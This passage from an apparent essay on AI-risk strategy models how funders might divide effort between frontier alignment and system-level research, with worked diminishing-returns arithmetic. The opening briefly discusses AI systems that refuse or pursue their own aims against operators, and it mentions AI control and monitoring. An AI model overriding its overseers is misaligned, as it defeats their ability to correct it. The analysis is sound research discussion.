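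Developers could also separate orders to stop from orders to act. A system might always shut down when an authorised person tells it to, but refuse to help anyone overthrow a government. Operators would keep their main protection against a misaligned system without gaining an army that obeys every order. Some danger would remain, because a plotter could shut down the systems that protect a rival, and a system could misjudge which orders are illegitimate.

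Part of the conflict depends on whether researchers can verify a system's goals. Until they can do so reliably, people have good reason to keep the power to correct the system and to rely on courts, colleagues and auditors to restrain its operator. If researchers learn to verify those goals, people can let the system refuse more orders. Even if every technical problem were solved, people would still have to decide, as a matter of principle, whose orders should count and who may overrule them.

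Several kinds of work could reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which would make a model's behaviour harder to subvert, and on AI control, which aims to keep even an untrustworthy system from doing harm. They are more hopeful about social measures, such as independent risk assessments, clear liability and less pressure to race, because these rarely reduce one risk by increasing the other.

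Developers could measure part of the trade-off by giving copies of a model different amounts of alignment training, asking each to carry out a long simulated plot for its operator, and recording how often it refused, how often it succeeded and how often it pursued its own aims. A technique that increased the model's reliability on legitimate tasks but not its usefulness to the plotter would be more worth developing than one that increased both equally.

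## How to divide research effort when the right framing is uncertain

Funders have to divide their budgets even when they can't tell which framing is right. Dafoe argued for a broad portfolio because he was very unsure which dynamics would matter most. He wanted people worried about the long-term risks of AI to build a "Metropolis", a hub closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an isolated "Island". In a metropolis, an engineer who designs inspections for data centres could ask an arms-control expert how governments have deceived inspectors before.

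Dafoe admitted that breadth makes it harder to set priorities. A funder who gives every subject some weight has more applications to compare than one who gives most subjects none, and may have to choose between a study of treaty law and an experiment on a model's internal workings. The funder cannot support work on every problem in social science and computer science.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes choosing projects by how much harm they would reduce, whatever discipline they come from. It warns that a field limited to the methods of safety engineering would neglect theoretical and social research that matters for safety. Work on catastrophes would still come first if it reduced harm the most. This standard is sensible, but a funder who applies it has to estimate how much harm each project would prevent, and people with different framings disagree about those estimates.

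### A model with diminishing returns

A small model shows how a funder could combine such estimates. Suppose there are two kinds of work, frontier alignment and system-level research. Each has a weight *w*, which is the probability of the scenario it addresses, multiplied by the stakes and by how much researchers can do about it. If *n* units of effort already go to one kind of work and a funder adds *x*, the value of the total is

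w × ln(n + x)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. One more unit adds about w/(n + x), so it adds less where many people already work.

Suppose that frontier alignment has a weight of 0.6 and already receives 80 units, while system-level research has a weight of 0.4 and receives 20. A funder has 20 more units to allocate. The next unit is worth 0.6/80 = 0.0075 in frontier alignment and 0.4/20 = 0.02 in system-level research. After 19 units have gone to system-level research, the twentieth is still worth about 0.01 there, which is more than 0.0075. All 20 should therefore go to system-level research, even though frontier alignment has the greater weight.

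If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the best division is 16 units for the frontier and 4 for system-level research, because the next unit is then worth 0.01 in either field.

| Weight on frontier alignment | New units for frontier alignment | New units for system-level research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0 |

This pattern arises because, with logarithmic returns, the best division of total effort is proportional to the weights. The total here is 120 units, including the 20 new ones, and alignment already has 80, or two thirds. Alignment should therefore get new units only if its weight is above 2/3. If its weight is above 5/6, its share of the total is more than 100 units, so it should get all 20 new ones. The funder should split the new units only if the weight is between these two values.

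Few people could say with confidence whether their weight is 0.7 or 0.8, but mistaking one for the other would lose only about 14% of the best possible gain. At a weight of 0.75, the best choice is to give 10 units each to alignment and system-level research. A funder who gave all 20 to system-level research would still achieve 91% of the best possible gain, and one who gave all 20 to alignment would achieve 88%. Mistakes lose more when the weight is further from 0.75. At 0.6, giving all 20 units to alignment achieves less than half of the best possible gain.

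The funder also needs to know what others are funding. If another foundation has just added 20 units to system-level research, the best division at a weight of 0.6 changes from 0 and 20 to 4 and 16.

If returns were constant, each new unit would be worth *w* however many people already worked in the field. All 20 units would then go to the field with the higher weight, even if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49. So in this model, uncertainty about the right framing justifies a mixed portfolio only if returns diminish.

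### How well the assumptions hold

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. Suppose a problem is equally likely to take 10, 100 or 1,000 years of work. Raising the effort from 10 years to 100 adds a one in three chance of solving it. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds the same chance but takes ten times as much additional work.

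Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers lines of inquiry whose promise varies over many orders of magnitude. If researchers can recognise the best ones and pursue them early, later effort adds very little. A field that has already tried its best ideas would then merit even less new funding than logarithmic returns would imply.

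**Minimum team size.** The logarithm is a poor guide when a task requires a large minimum amount of work. A post for the Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that can't be finished without 1,000 units of routine work. In the case where the best division was 16 units for alignment and 4 for system-level work, suppose a system-level team needs at least 5 units to do anything useful. The funder should give it 5, which is almost as good as the ideal division. If the team needs 10, the funder does better to give all 20 units to alignment or find a partner to share the funding.

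**Specialist skills.** The model assumes that researchers would be equally productive in either field, but an expert in neural networks may know little about treaties. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an alignment researcher should move to system-level research only if she would be at least three eighths as productive there. Once 20 units of effort have gone into system-level research, she should move only if she would be at least three quarters as productive. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and stresses well-planned training and recruitment. Changing the balance through new students may be easier than persuading established researchers to retrain.

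The talk *What does and doesn't AI mean for effective altruism* (Cotton-Barratt, 2017) illustrated the same problem with Harry Potter and his friends. Hermione is better than Harry and Ron at all three tasks, but she can do only one, so the group has to find the best overall assignment. Similarly, a person choosing a career should ask where they would add the most given what others can do, which may not be the subject they consider most important.

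The best division of effort depends on urgency, because work that arrives after the danger is worthless. Suppose system-level research takes five years to produce results, and there is an even chance that the critical decisions come sooner. The weight of system-level research then falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If alignment keeps its weight of 0.6, the best division changes from 0 for alignment and 20 for system-level research to 10 for each.

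*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) concluded that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. More people will probably work on later risks before they arrive, so each extra person will add less. This doesn't always favour alignment. Some system-level dangers are already here, since hundreds of agents have attacked a company together, and a treaty may need an earlier start than a technical test because governments take years to negotiate.

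In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind argues for leaving some problems until later because research on them now may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. The company expects no large sudden jumps in capability as long as inputs grow smoothly, so it thinks it will foresee the deferred risks in time to deal with them, provided safety research speeds up along with AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more worried about delay, partly because early decisions about new technologies can set precedents for later ones.

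Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the related choice of how one AI company should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. When the computing power for safety research comes out of the customers' share, the company should generally put more into safety early on, because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, but Gan notes that these figures rest on people's judgements of risk and are not estimates of the real probability. Because the model treats safety knowledge as a single stock, it supports early safety work in general but can't be used to choose between alignment and system-level research.

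### Work that matters in several scenarios

Some research would be useful whichever framing is right. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the next unit of effort is worth the same in both fields, so a project that helps in both scenarios beats specialised work if it is more than half as effective in each. At 0.6 and 0.4, it has to be more than about 73% as effective in each, because specialised system-level work is worth much more than specialised work in the other field. A broadly useful project can therefore be a worse choice than one that addresses a single neglected problem.

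Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about when advanced AI might arrive. He discusses four periods: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in 25 to 60 years, and later. Someone who expects AI within 10 years has no time to complete a degree and a doctorate, while someone who expects it in 40 years can help to build an academic field. Cotton-Barratt advises against working only on what seems good for every period, because people may notice the best opportunities only when they imagine one future in detail. He thinks the organisers of most projects should have a main scenario in mind, then check whether the project would do harm in the others.

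For example, a campaigner who is sure that AI will arrive in five years might tell everyone to panic. If it takes 25, people may ignore the next warning. The same check applies across framings, because making systems more obedient can help people who want to seize power. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a unit of alignment work does net harm if it undoes more than three eighths of a unit of system-level work.

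People with very different expectations about AI have agreed that some research is worth doing. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved and deserves investment. They named research on monitoring models' written reasoning, understanding their internal mechanisms, supervising systems that are hard for people to check, and predicting how training carries over to new situations. They also agreed on the need for ways to control AI systems even if alignment fails.

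They supported independent audits, detailed safety reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They all thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how far control could go. *AI 2027* expected controls other than alignment to fail as systems became increasingly superhuman, so it considered alignment far more important in the long run.

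This agreement is good evidence that such work is useful under both the decisive-strategic-advantage and general-purpose-technology framings. It is weaker evidence that the work is useful under the other two, because the article gives little attention to rivalry between developers or interactions among agents with different owners. The gap is easy to fill in some cases. Auditors could test groups of agents as well as single models, and safety reports could list the tests a company shortened to release sooner.

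RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it. The report recommends investments that are valuable across scenarios, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, and separates these from strategies that make sense only on particular assumptions, such as waiting to see how AI affects jobs. But it concedes that many of these preparations may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives within a few years. Even measures that are useful under every framing can therefore take too long to help.

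In another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) set broader goals. They argue that humanity needs a way to live with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough security among rivals to make that possible. Supporters of all four framings could accept these goals, but they would still disagree about which project to fund first.

### The case for concentrating effort

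A few decisions may matter far more than the rest. If one company is about to let AI take over its research, a method that makes this safer could be worth more than years of work on problems that will arise only if people survive the transition. Talent is also scarce. If only a dozen people can supervise new alignment researchers, and three of them are sent to other fields, alignment might also lose the students they would have supervised.

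Concentration is especially attractive if partial success is worth little. Suppose an alignment method starts to work only after 100 units of effort, and 80 have already gone into it. The funder's 20 units would complete it, while putting them into system-level research would leave the earlier work wasted. This argument is strong only if there is good reason to think the threshold is near 100. If it could as easily be 200 or 2,000, the problem's difficulty is unknown, and the logarithm is a reasonable guide.

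A large difference in weight can also justify concentrating effort despite diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, divides money among causes as different as global health and catastrophic risk. In *Worldview diversification*, a 2016 essay explaining this approach, the funder (then called the Open Philanthropy Project) guessed that, for some causes, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose this is true of ten options, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Giving one unit to each option yields 5 + 9 = 14, while giving all ten units to the best option yields only 5 × 2 = 10. If the best option were 50 times as good, spreading the money would yield 59 and concentrating it would yield 100. With these numbers, an even spread does more good only if the best option is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

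The essay does not recommend diversification to someone who gives $100,000 a year, because a small donor barely affects a field's total funding. A single researcher also has little effect on the overall balance of a field, and so can specialise completely while the field stays diverse.

Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but Coefficient Giving argues in *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, that philanthropists have no equivalent of bankruptcy. If a foundation's project fails, the foundation loses the money, but the world's other safety work still has value. The foundation can therefore accept a high risk of achieving nothing for a chance of achieving a great deal.

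### The case for spreading it

The best reason to spread effort is that the weights may be badly wrong. They combine guesses about probabilities, stakes and tractability, and an error in any of these affects the result. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* tested several rules in a simulation, including trusting the estimates completely and preparing for the worst case. Giving each cause money in proportion to its estimated value came closest, on average, to the best allocation.

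Proportional division is also the best rule for total effort in the model above. But a funder who divides only new money this way ignores the work others already do. With 20 new units and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that funder would give 12 units to alignment and 8 to system-level research, and gain about a fifth less than by giving all 20 to system-level research.

Doubt about a weight is not always a reason to spread money more evenly. A funder who thinks the weight on alignment is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8 should use 0.7, which means 4 units for alignment and 16 for system-level research. The case for a more even spread is stronger if the funder can learn from the results. Suppose it has 20 units this year and expects 200 next year. Spending two units to find out whether laboratory results about groups of agents apply to real markets might achieve little directly, but it could improve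 how the funder spends next year's 200.

Learning helps only if someone acts on it. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing plans when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They also warn that AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without causing a dramatic change in policy. A funder could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which part of its budget to reconsider and when.

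Coefficient Giving thinks the strongest argument for diversification is that people's values may have no common scale. For example, there may be no neutral way to compare the suffering of farm animals with the survival of humanity. This argument applies less well to the four framings of AI risk, which differ mainly in their assumptions about what AI will be like and how it will cause harm. Evidence can settle some of those questions, but values still matter for some comparisons, such as between extinction and a comfortable future in which humans have no power.

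AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna gave a different reason for variety in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it covers reasonable assumptions that nobody else is exploring. She valued MIRI's controversial early work partly for this reason, and wanted more research on AI built from many separate parts, the subject of Drexler's work. She also suggested that funders reject weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. A lottery would protect unusual ideas from reviewers who share one framing, but it would also ignore what the reviewers know about which of the remaining proposals is best.

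Variety is not valuable in itself, so a funder needs some reason to think that a neglected subject is promising. People may have neglected it because it leads nowhere. Philosophers of science have used computer models to study whether a scientific community benefits when its members search in different ways. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in an influential model by Weisberg and Muldoon, which had seemed to show such a benefit, and argued that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy.

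A portfolio can also fail if each part has its own fixed budget. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) points out that dividing money this way may rule out changes that would be better from every worldview. Suppose an alignment team and a system-level team have £1 million each. Each could buy 10 units of benefit for its own scenario, while a joint project would produce 7 units for each scenario per £1 million. Neither team would fund the joint project alone, but if both did, each would get 14 units. Funders could look for such projects by asking their teams what they would pay for together.

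### Written answers or trained people

How a funder should divide its money also depends on what it expects research to produce. Dafoe describes research as a way to create assets that later help someone, such as an engineer, a general or a head of state, make a good decision. In what he calls the product model, the main asset is a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model well because its value comes largely from a usable vaccine. In the field-building model, research matters mostly because it trains people, connects them and earns them the trust of decision-makers.

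Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written answers. For technical AI safety, he thought the written product mattered more but still made up less than half of the value. Both estimates were judgements, and as the director of a research centre he had both experience of training researchers and a professional interest in it.

Choosing the wrong framing wastes less under the field-building model, because trained people can move to a new problem more easily than written results can be applied to one. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of being the right subject and system-level research 40%, and each grant is worth 100 if its subject is right. On a strict product model, a grant for the wrong subject is worth nothing, so the expected values are 60 and 40. Now suppose trained people account for 60% of the value of the alignment grant and 80% of the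 other, and half of that value remains if the subject is wrong. The expected values become 72 and 64, so the choice between the two grants matters much less and the quality of the applicants matters more.

Dafoe supports his view with the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that no one could have planned for, including espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of a few negotiators. The most serious American plan needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and Dafoe thinks that Bernard Baruch, who presented it, argued for it poorly. This is evidence that experts have to be available when leaders decide. It also shows that field-building has limits, since the attempt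 failed even with those experts there.

Under the field-building model, funders still need to consider the quality of written work. Dafoe thought funding good research might be the best way to build a field, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify the spending partly by the skilled people it produces.

He also thought the product model became more suitable as a problem grew clearer and more urgent, which has happened to some problems since he wrote in 2020. For example, governments that want to pace AI development need to know how to measure the computing power used for training, and a working method next year would be more useful than a new generation of experts in ten years. A funder who expects the important decisions soon should therefore pay people who already have the skills to answer specific questions. A funder who expects them in the 2040s has time to train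 students, and has less need to know now which framing those students will use.
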